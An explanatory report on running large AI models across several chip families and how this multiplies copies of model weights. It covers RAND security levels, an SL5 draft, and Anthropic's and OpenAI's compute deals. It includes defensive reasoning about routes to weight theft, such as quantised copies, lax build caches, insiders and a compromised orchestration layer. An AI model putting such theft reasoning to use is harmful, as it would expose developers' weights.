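# Serving AI models on Nvidia, TPU, Trainium and AMD chips: the reasons, the extra software stacks and the security of model weights

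## Serving stacks, chip families and copies of the weights

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD makes competing GPUs, Google designs accelerators called TPUs, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. Each vendor has its own toolchain, meaning the compilers, libraries and debugging tools that turn a model's code into programs for its chips. Accelerators that share a toolchain form a chip family. Moving a model from one family to another takes real engineering work, but several large developers now run the same model on more than one family, mostly to get enough capacity, pay less for it and bargain better with suppliers.

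Each chip family a developer adds needs its own version of the model's weight files, and its own software and staff with some access to those files. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the owner knowing.

### From the stored file to an answer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it applies to the input along the way. Training finds them by repeatedly nudging each one up or down to improve the outputs. The trained weights are just a file. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up two terabytes.

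*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target a model's weights rather than its training data or code. The weights are the result of everything the developer spent, including training costs of reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use them, the thief would need only the model's architecture (how the network's layers fit together) and the computing power to run it. The thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

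Serving, also called inference, means running a trained model to answer users' requests. When a developer starts serving the two-terabyte model on a new group of accelerators, the host machine, an ordinary server that houses the accelerators, fetches the encrypted file from central storage, obtains a key and decrypts it. In a conventional setup, the weights are then readable in the host's memory.

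A conversion program then rewrites the weights for the target chip, because chip families differ in the number formats their arithmetic units handle and in how a matrix must be laid out in memory for the chip to read it quickly. The program often also rounds the weights to fewer bits, a step called quantisation, which shrinks the example model to roughly one terabyte at 8 bits per weight and half a terabyte at 4.

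The converted weights take up a terabyte at 8 bits, more than any single accelerator in common use can hold, so software splits them into slices. Eight accelerators would hold 125 gigabytes each, and chips with half the memory would need sixteen slices. The host loads each slice into its accelerator's memory, and the system reads the weights again for every token it produces. The weights stay in that memory while the model is running, normally unencrypted because the arithmetic units cannot multiply encrypted numbers.

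Developers usually run the conversion job once and save the converted weights for servers to fetch, because converting at every start would be slow. The original file, the saved conversion, any cached copy on a host's disk and the slices in accelerator memory can all exist at the same time, and each complete set is enough to run the model.

### The layers, and who can touch them

A serving stack is everything between the stored weights and the answer on one chip family. A typical stack has seven layers. The last column shows roughly how much of each layer a developer has to replace when it adds another chip family.

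| Layer | Its job | Who can change it, or reach the weights through it | New for each family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Holds the readable weights and does the arithmetic | The vendor's designers, the factory, anyone with physical access | Entirely |
| Firmware | Starts the chip and controls its memory and links | The vendor's engineers, staff who install updates | Entirely |
| Driver | Lets the host's operating system send data and programs to the chip | The vendor's engineers, host administrators | Almost entirely |
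| Compiler and kernels | Turn model code into programs for the chip | Vendor engineers, the developer's performance engineers, open-source contributors | Mostly |
| Serving software | Loads the weights, queues requests, returns answers | The developer's inference engineers, open-source maintainers | In part |
| Host machine | Runs the operating system, keeps caches, feeds the accelerators | The cloud provider, system administrators | Often |
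| Operators | Deploy, debug and repair | On-call engineers, data-centre staff, sometimes vendor support | In part |

(A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator.)

Some people in the third column don't need the weights. A compiler engineer, for example, can test most things on random numbers of the right shape. But random numbers are not much help when a model gives slightly worse answers on a new chip than on the old one, and someone will probably want to inspect the real weights. RAND points out that popular debugging software gives its user full access to the weights, which breaks the rules it proposes for any developer worried about insiders.

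### Converted weights and compiled artifacts

Porting a model to a new chip produces two sorts of file, and they need different protection.

Converted weights are always sensitive. Changing the layout only reorders the numbers, and a competent thief can restore the original order. Quantisation discards information, but not enough to make the weights useless to a thief. RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models perform decently and tells developers to assume a thief would take 4 bits per weight even where the model uses more.

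That affects one of RAND's main defences, a cap on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A cap of 1 percent of the model's size per year would let out 20 gigabytes of the two-terabyte file each year, so a thief would need a century to steal it all. The 4-bit version is only 500 gigabytes, which would take 25 years at that rate. RAND adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each token, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Stealing a quarter of the 4-bit file would take a little over six years. RAND advises assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one.

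A compiled artifact is the program file that a toolchain produces for one model on one chip. In the simplest case it holds instructions and the addresses where the chip will find the weights, and it cannot produce output without those weights. But some compilers can write weights into the file as constants, which lets them do some of the computation in advance. An artifact that contains weights may then be stored with ordinary software, in build caches or in packages that engineers share, where access rules may be much looser than those for the weight store.

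Even a compiled artifact that contains no weights can reveal the model's design, including the sizes of the matrices, the number of layers, the number formats and perhaps how the model picks its subnetworks. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 RAND work, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count quantisation methods and mixture-of-experts routing among the techniques that may deserve protection. They give such techniques a separate scale of security levels, and say a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2. By that reasoning, such a developer would protect a compiled artifact at level 4 if it contains weights and at level 2 if it doesn't. Someone has to check whether it contains weights for each compiler and each set of compiler options.

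### How many builds

A build, meaning one model prepared for one kind of chip in one number format, yields a set of converted weights and at least one compiled artifact. The simplest count is

builds = models × chip families × chip generations × number formats

where the generations are those in use within each family. A developer with three models, two generations and two formats has 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 12 builds on one family. On four families it has 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48. If it updates every model monthly, that comes to 576 builds a year, and it has to delete the old ones as well as protect the new ones.

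Real counts are usually lower, because developers retire old generations and few would put every model on every chip. Suppose the first family has all 12 builds, the second runs three models on two generations in one format (6), the third runs two models on one generation in one format (2), and the fourth runs one model in one build (1). The total is 21 builds, less than half of the 48 needed if all four families had 12.

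Sharing weight files between chips further reduces the number of files, but not the number of compiled artifacts. If both generations of each family can read the same files, 48 builds need only 24 sets of converted weights. If all four families could start from the same two formats and rearrange the numbers while loading, six sets would be enough, but every serving host would then do the rearranging with readable weights in its memory. The number of compiled artifacts can also rise, because a compiler may need a separate one for each way of splitting the model or each maximum request length.

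The number of running copies of a model depends on traffic, while the number of builds depends on how many chip families the developer uses. With eight accelerators to a copy, 80,000 accelerators hold 10,000 running copies, whether they come from one vendor or four. But each added family brings more builds, more software and more specialists. A developer that moves a quarter of its traffic to a new family may have no more running copies than before, but it has a new set of files and a new group of people who know how to make them.

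### The advice to keep copies few

The 2024 RAND report is still the usual starting point for protecting weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, and defines five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on copies of the weights |
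|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access limited to some employees |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, a check on copies across the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A small number of central locations, hardened interfaces |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate machines, hardware limits on output |
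| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

One of the 38 routes is to find an extra, less secure copy. RAND stresses that such a copy defeats otherwise comprehensive security, and this is the reasoning behind much of SL3. Each copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. At most 20 people should be able to make copies, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 100 to run their own code against them through a channel that limits output. Code that touches the weights should offer only simple forms of access and include as little outside software as possible.

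These rules are hard to follow with four chip families. If each family needs five engineers who can produce converted weights, four families use up the whole allowance of 20. If the executive had to approve 576 builds a year one by one, the approval would become a formality. RAND does allow for a pre-approved number of copies, so a developer could approve an automated conversion system once, but that system would then become one of the most valuable targets in the company. The rule about outside software is the hardest to follow, since every toolchain is itself a large body of outside software. RAND suspected that popular machine-learning platforms would fail the strict review it wants at SL4, because they depend on so many other packages.

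These numbers are based on expert judgement, not on measured break-ins. The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less at each higher level. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about output limits. The doubters have a point about public services, because a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, is four terabytes of legitimate output, twice the size of the example model. The case against stray copies of the weights looks much stronger than the case for any particular limit on the number of people with access.

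### What others have added since

The most detailed addition is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and data-centre operators. It would confine the most sensitive models to "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each sit in one building and run only tested, signed code. It bans interactive programming inside the enclaves, which would make a new chip hard to debug there. The weights would arrive encrypted and become readable only within the accelerator, after it had proved its identity and configuration through attestation (a signed statement from the hardware), so a compromised host could not read them.

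This shifts much of the burden onto the chip, and Thiergart and colleagues find that current accelerators vary in these protections and that gaps remain. Vendors have to design such features in before a chip is manufactured, so the draft advises developers to press their requirements years ahead. A developer that uses four chip families has to persuade four vendors. However, the draft covers a narrower case than public serving. Its network has no outside connections and is intended mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, so applying the draft to a chatbot with millions of users means extrapolating.

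RAND judged in a 2024 report that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the report's lead author has since called for a national effort to reach it (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly SL3, but a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops, which SL2 already forbids. Neither source offers much evidence. If any company still keeps weights on laptops, SL3 is a generous estimate for that company.

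### Does variety help or hurt?

The US government's standard catalogue of security controls, which the SL5 draft builds on, recommends diverse technology because one flaw or one compromised supplier then does less damage. It also warns that the added complexity "could ultimately lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations". Thiergart and colleagues apply the idea to network encryption by placing two devices from different suppliers in series, so that an attacker has to break both. Serving stacks, however, run in parallel and each holds the weights, so a thief needs to break only one.

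That suggests more chip families mean more risk of theft, but it doesn't show whether the risk grows in proportion to the number of families, more slowly, or faster. Stacks from different vendors reuse some of the same code, so a fourth stack may bring fewer new flaws than the first did, and a developer that has already secured three has presumably learned from doing so. But the same security team now has four toolchains to review and patch, and it understands the newest one least.

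## Anthropic: one model on four kinds of chip

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses all four toolchains. In April 2026 it listed only Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs as the chips that train and run Claude. By July it was also using AMD GPUs.

### How the fleet grew

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs. The deal was worth tens of billions of dollars and would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Companies measure large fleets by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. In November Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for capacity built on Nvidia GPUs. At the same time, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic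 IPO Preview*.

Two larger agreements followed in April 2026. On 6 April Anthropic signed with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google make TPUs, for several gigawatts of the next TPU generation from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* estimates the total at about 3.5 gigawatts, spread over 2027 to 2031. Two weeks later Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, and it expected nearly a gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026.

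In May Anthropic began renting Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns large AI data centres. Under the first contract, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the capacity at over 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. More contracts followed. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, as of October, they could add up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026.

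Under an agreement dated 22 July, AMD will supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 series GPUs, starting with the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic was already using an older AMD chip, the MI355X, so it had some kind of working AMD software stack before it placed this order.

Anthropic has added suppliers faster than it has added chip families. It also buys capacity from the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and Forkast reports a six-year, $10 billion deal for 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, in Norway. A new supplier of Nvidia GPUs brings new host machines and operators, but Anthropic can reuse its Nvidia kernels and converted weights. Adding AMD's chips also required a new toolchain.

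Outsiders cannot easily list all the companies involved. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's share prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. It found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to the cloud company Akamai, but Akamai does not appear in its prospectus.

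### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed that prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, the company writes that it manages all four chip families "as a single, fungible pool", as quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The pool's software, a "proprietary orchestration layer", assigns work to particular chips and clouds. It took "years of significant investment" to build, and Anthropic credits it with lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

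A system like this must track which clusters have a working build of each model, how busy they are, and which customers' requests may go there. It doesn't need to hold the weights, but it presumably has permission to start copies of Claude on any of the four stacks. An attacker who took it over could therefore look for the least secure stack and start a copy there.

Anthropic also warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors. They need chips for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs", and they could learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete. All three own shares in Anthropic and sell access to Claude through their clouds.

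As Forlini reports it, the warning is about capacity and business information and does not mention theft of the weights. Still, Google and Amazon design the TPU and Trainium chips, write the compilers and run many of the host machines, so on those two chip families Anthropic depends on a competitor at nearly every layer of the serving stack. Neither company has an obvious reason to abuse that position. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon values its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it, and a theft that ruined Anthropic would destroy much of the value of those holdings. But an Amazon engineer who has a grudge or is taking money from abroad does not share the company's financial interest in protecting the weights.

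Anthropic's response is a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that contractors run. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The first data centre opened in 2026. These data centres reduce Anthropic's dependence on its competitors, but they make the contractors' staff part of the serving stack.

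### What the spending totals count

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they include different things. Some also contain errors. Forlini describes $417 billion of commitments as a single deal signed on 31 December 2025, which looks like a misreading. Anthropic's purchase commitments on that date were only $54.6 billion, with another $50.2 billion in leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Most of the $417 billion must therefore come from contracts signed later.

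*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a total of at least $475 billion, but the $389.9 billion of it for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX combines minimum payments with a maximum. Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least the stated amounts, while the $120.5 billion for SpaceX is the most it could pay, and either side can end the SpaceX contracts early.

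*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) both put the total at about $800 billion. Anthropic had left its own total blank at that point. It filled in the figure on 2 November (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*) and raised it slightly on 10 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

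| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud capacity, with SpaceX at its maximum | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for extra TPU capacity in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | Compute contracts as a whole, rounded | Downing, Mowshowitz |
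| $895.4 billion | Compute and infrastructure contracts, without the extra TPU capacity | Sean |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, as updated on 10 November | EconoTimes |

The figure to use is $900.9 billion, which covers payments through 2045, with only $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Adding the extra TPU capacity would take the total past $1 trillion. These totals cover research and training as well as serving Claude. Downing reports that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

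### Not enough capacity from one supplier

Anthropic's main explanation for buying from so many companies is that it keeps running short of compute. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April 2026. When it announced the Amazon deal, it admitted that this growth had "impacted reliability and performance" for free and paying subscribers, especially at peak hours. Anthropic also wrote in its prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past.

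New orders from the usual supplier take too long to fix a shortage like that. Anthropic arranges capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so an order from October 2025 would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027, long after revenue had tripled. Only chips that someone else had already installed could help sooner, which is probably why Anthropic went to SpaceX. Anthropic raised Claude's usage limits when it announced that deal.

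Judging by the delivery dates, Anthropic would also have had far less new capacity in 2026 if it had relied on either Amazon or Google alone. Amazon was to bring nearly a gigawatt online by the end of 2026, and Google well over one. Google's next large batch and AMD's first gigawatt both start in 2027, and Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft began only in November 2026.

Anthropic reports that demand exceeded its capacity even with every supplier it had, and suppliers do run late. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was behind schedule. But nobody has published an offer that a supplier turned down, so Amazon might have been able to build two gigawatts if Anthropic had offered it all the money.

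Anthropic's financial planning makes shortages more likely. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company loses customers to competitors if it has too little capacity and may not be able to pay its bills if it has too much. To stay solvent, it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it buys only what that scenario can support, it should run short about nine times out of ten. It then has to buy quickly from whoever has chips, which is much easier if Claude already runs on every kind. I think this is the best argument for supporting four chip families, but it also worries me, because a security team has the least time to review capacity bought in a hurry.

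A shortage of computing capacity explains Anthropic's use of several suppliers better than its use of several kinds of chip, because many clouds rent out Nvidia GPUs. But Google and Amazon fill much of their data centres with their own chips, so a customer that wants gigawatts from Amazon more or less has to accept Trainium. AMD sells chips, not space in data centres, so its deal helps only if chips are scarcer than buildings and power, or if its chips are cheaper.

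### What the chips cost

The price argument is much harder to check. When Anthropic announced its TPU and Trainium deals, Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud praised the "strong price-performance" of TPUs and Andy Jassy of Amazon promised "significantly lower cost" from Trainium, but both were selling the chips. Anthropic published many of its contracts with the prospectus, but Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that it had blacked out the prices per pod (a large group of linked chips).

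A fair comparison needs two numbers for each chip family:

cost per token = dollars per megawatt per year ÷ tokens per megawatt per year

Disclosed deals allow rough estimates of the first number. 22V Research (2026) puts the Nscale and Lambda deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin at about $16 million per megawatt per year. The Norwegian deal for the same system works out at $12.5 million.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports roughly $35 billion of debt behind more than a gigawatt of leased TPU systems. That is $7 million per megawatt a year if the systems are counted as one gigawatt and the debt is spread over five years, the length of Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom. Interest at 6 to 9 percent would add $1 million to $2 million, and 22V Research prices a building with a power connection at $2 million. The total is $10 million to $11 million per megawatt a year,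 before electricity, staff and any part of the purchase that the debt didn't cover.

TPUs may well be cheaper per megawatt. But at a TPU price of $11 million, the Nvidia system would be cheaper per token if its output of tokens per megawatt were more than about 14 percent higher (at the Norwegian price) or 45 percent higher (at the Nscale and Lambda price). No published measurement shows whether it is that much higher for Claude. The difference depends on the model, the length of the requests and how well engineers have tuned the kernels, so a software update could reverse the ranking. Claims that custom chips are "30 to 60 percent cheaper" are worth ignoring unless they come with such a measurement.

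Prices calculated from other contracts are plainly wrong. Dividing Amazon's $100 billion by ten years and 5 gigawatts gives $2 million per megawatt a year, about the price of an empty building. This is too low because the $100 billion is a minimum payment and the 5 gigawatts is a maximum capacity. The first SpaceX contract gives $50 million per megawatt a year, or nearly $8 per GPU per hour, but according to InterCapital, the payment covers two SpaceX clusters, and the published number of GPUs may cover only one.

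The suppliers' investments make the chips' prices even harder to compare. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent it is owed as notes at 9 percent interest instead of cash, and AMD's deal includes a promise of up to $5 billion in equity. An expensive chip with a generous loan may suit Anthropic better than a cheaper chip without one. Liang (2026) says in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* that using several kinds of chip also gives Anthropic bargaining power over Nvidia.

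Computing cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. Zinner notes that Anthropic attributes the change to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered, so the change is weak evidence that its chips are cheap. Price is a plausible reason for these deals, but the shortage is much better documented and could explain most of them on its own.

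### How freely work can move

Fungible chips would be interchangeable, but Anthropic has claimed less than that in its other statements. In April 2026 it wrote that having several kinds of chip lets it match each job to the chips that suit it best, which implies that they are not fully interchangeable. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, repeated the point about matching when AMD announced its deal.

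Different jobs strain different parts of a chip. To answer a request, the system first processes the whole prompt at once, which mostly needs fast arithmetic. It then generates the answer token by token, which mostly needs fast memory for rereading the weights. Training also needs fast links between thousands of chips. A single vendor can also make chips for different jobs. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes a new Trainium variant, Trainium3SR, as Amazon's entry into low-latency computing.

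Anthropic has disclosed little about which jobs run on which chips. It calls Amazon its primary provider for training and for "mission-critical workloads", though it also serves Claude on Trainium. It used Claude to cut the software work for AMD's MI355X from as much as 12 months to about three days. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) specifies that this covered prompt processing, one of the two stages of serving a model, for one Claude model.

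How quickly work can move between chip families depends on what Anthropic has prepared. If copies of a model are already running on both TPUs and Trainium, the orchestration layer can send the next request to either almost instantly. If Trainium hosts have the converted weights but no running copy, they need time to load one. If no Trainium build exists, engineers have to make and test it first. An interchangeable pool of chips therefore requires converted weights for every important model to be ready to load on every chip family, and RAND advises against spreading copies this way.

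If a conversation moves to a different chip family partway through, the new chip usually has to process the earlier text again, because the system normally keeps the intermediate results in the first chip's memory, in a layout that suits that chip. Anthropic also has to check that answers are equally good on every kind of chip. In 2025, a fault in the TPU compiler made some of Claude's answers worse, but only on TPUs.

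Contracts limit the savings from moving work. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by mid-2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean calculates that this averages about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic moves work away from Amazon and spends less there than the minimum, it still has to pay Amazon the difference. When Anthropic has already paid for capacity, it is cheapest to use whichever chips are idle.

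The SpaceX contracts are the flexible part of Anthropic's computing commitments. They cost $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, which is more than the average annual minimums for the three big clouds combined. After early 2027, either company can end them on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did, Anthropic would have three months to find room for the work elsewhere, and being able to use TPUs or Trainium would matter a great deal.

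Some work also has to run in a particular region or cloud because of where customers want their data. The Amazon deal includes more capacity in Asia and Europe, where some customers want their data to stay. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Many marketplace customers presumably chose Amazon or Google because they already keep their data there, and they might object if Anthropic processed it in a competitor's cloud.

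Buildings last longer than chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, four times as long as the Broadcom chip leases. Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. Anthropic therefore has considerable freedom to change its mix of chips over several years, but much less within any given week.

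### A possible fifth family

Anthropic may add a chip of its own. It revealed the plan in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026). The chip is for inference, and Samsung will reportedly manufacture it (Martindale, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, 2026).

This could strengthen or weaken the security of the weights. Anthropic could build in attestation and encrypted memory from the start, without first persuading a vendor. It could also keep the compiler and firmware small and let few outsiders touch them. But security researchers around the world look for flaws in Nvidia's products, and a chip that only one company uses would get far less scrutiny.

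Even a good chip of its own would not let Anthropic drop the others soon. Its minimum payments to Google run until 2033 and those to Amazon until 2036, so it will probably be securing TPU and Trainium stacks for most of the next decade. 22V Research expects chips made with Broadcom, a group that includes TPUs, to pass 70 percent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of this decade, with Nvidia's share peaking in 2027.

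## OpenAI: new suppliers as bargaining power

OpenAI came late to using several kinds of chip. According to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026), it released its first production model on non-Nvidia hardware in February 2026. If every deal it has announced or reportedly planned goes ahead, it will use six chip families, two more than Anthropic. Like Anthropic, it wants more capacity at a lower price, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has been unusually open about bargaining with suppliers. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), she writes that "credible choice" among suppliers helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline".

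### From one supplier to several

By mid-October 2025 OpenAI had announced deals for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and 10 gigawatts of accelerators that it would design itself and develop with Broadcom. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev, OpenAI could make such deals only after it changed an agreement that had made Microsoft its exclusive source of computing capacity.

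The AMD agreement starts with one gigawatt of MI450 GPUs in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a price fixed in advance. According to OpenAI (2025), the first part vests (becomes usable) with the first gigawatt, and the rest vests as purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. Vesting also requires AMD's share price to hit certain targets and OpenAI to reach the technical and commercial milestones needed to deploy AMD chips at scale.

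Cerebras, which makes plate-sized chips, was the first of the new suppliers to serve OpenAI's users. Its hardware runs GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that produces over 1,000 tokens per second, reportedly about 15 times as fast as its predecessor. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Just Deployed Its First AI Model on Non-NVIDIA Chips* puts the contract at more than $10 billion for up to 750 megawatts over three years. OpenAI seems to have chosen Cerebras for its speed, so the deal is weak evidence about prices.

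Friar names AWS, Amazon's cloud, as a current supplier. AWS rents out both Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's own Trainium chips, and Friar doesn't say how OpenAI divides its work between them. She also lists AMD, but doesn't say whether its chips serve users yet.

OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its agreement with Broadcom set a target of late 2026 for the first racks and the end of 2029 for the last. In August 2026, OpenAI still planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) expect most of the first generation's production in late 2027. They give the next goal as 100 megawatts, 1 percent of the 10 gigawatts announced. Microsoft is expected to buy 40 percent of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño,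 a custom chip built for LLM inference*, so Microsoft's staff would probably handle the chip's software stack too.

The TPU purchase has been reported but not confirmed. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) each relied on one unnamed person, possibly the same one. Reuters had already reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia* (2026), but OpenAI soon replied that it had no active plans to use them in its products. A leak like this can help a buyer in negotiations even if no purchase follows.

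| Chips | Largest published figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 10 gigawatts | Serving users |
| Cerebras | 750 megawatts | Serving users since February 2026 |
| AMD GPUs | 6 gigawatts | Announced, with the first gigawatt due in late 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | None | AWS is a current supplier, but Trainium's share is unclear |
| Jalapeño | 10 gigawatts, over several years | Announced and tested in the lab, with deployment due by the end of 2026 |
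| Google TPUs | None | Reported, not announced |

### How an alternative limits the price

Suppose a developer buys all its capacity from Nvidia but could buy from a rival. Before it can switch, its engineers have to port the model, which means making it run well on the rival's chips. The developer gains by leaving Nvidia once

Nvidia's price per token > rival's price per token + cost of the port ÷ tokens served

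The right-hand side is the most Nvidia can charge without losing the customer. Suppose the rival charges $1.00 per million tokens, the port costs $200 million, and the developer expects to serve 10^15 tokens (a trillion a day for a little under three years). The port then adds $0.20 per million tokens, so Nvidia can charge at most $1.20 per million.

Once the developer has paid for the port, it can't get the $200 million back by staying with Nvidia. Only the rival's price matters for the developer's next purchase, so the ceiling on Nvidia's price falls to $1.00.

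In this example, that saving of $0.20 per million tokens only covers the cost of the port. The developer pays Nvidia up to $1.2 billion without the port, or $1.0 billion for the tokens plus $200 million for the engineering with it. So if Nvidia was already charging as much as it could, bargaining alone doesn't justify the port. The port is worthwhile if the work costs less than Nvidia assumed, if the developer needs the extra chips anyway, or if somebody else covers part of the bill. AMD's warrant does this for OpenAI, which earns AMD shares by deploying AMD's chips.

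The threat is also limited to work that OpenAI can move. Jalapeño can't train new models, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* argues that Nvidia's mature software makes training much harder to move off its chips than inference. If that is right, OpenAI can credibly threaten to move little besides its serving work.

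### Keeping the second stack ready

The ceiling stays at $1.00 only while the port works, and ports go out of date. OpenAI writes in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that each new model family needs new kernels and its own tuning on Jalapeño. If the developer skips one model and would need $50 million to catch up, spreading that sum over another 10^15 tokens raises the ceiling to $1.05. A buyer that wants the full benefit therefore has to port every important model, even if the second stack handles only 1 percent of its traffic, and a thief who breaks into that stack gets all of the weights.

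Bargaining gives a developer much less reason to keep the second stack patched. OpenAI's leverage over Nvidia depends on whether it could move its traffic next month, and a known security flaw in a driver makes little difference to that. Driver and firmware updates can also slow down or break tuned kernels, so engineers have to retest the kernels after each update. That work is easy to postpone on a stack with few users, so the stack could easily fall behind on patches. This argument rests on incentives alone, because there is no public data on how quickly AI developers patch their minor stacks.

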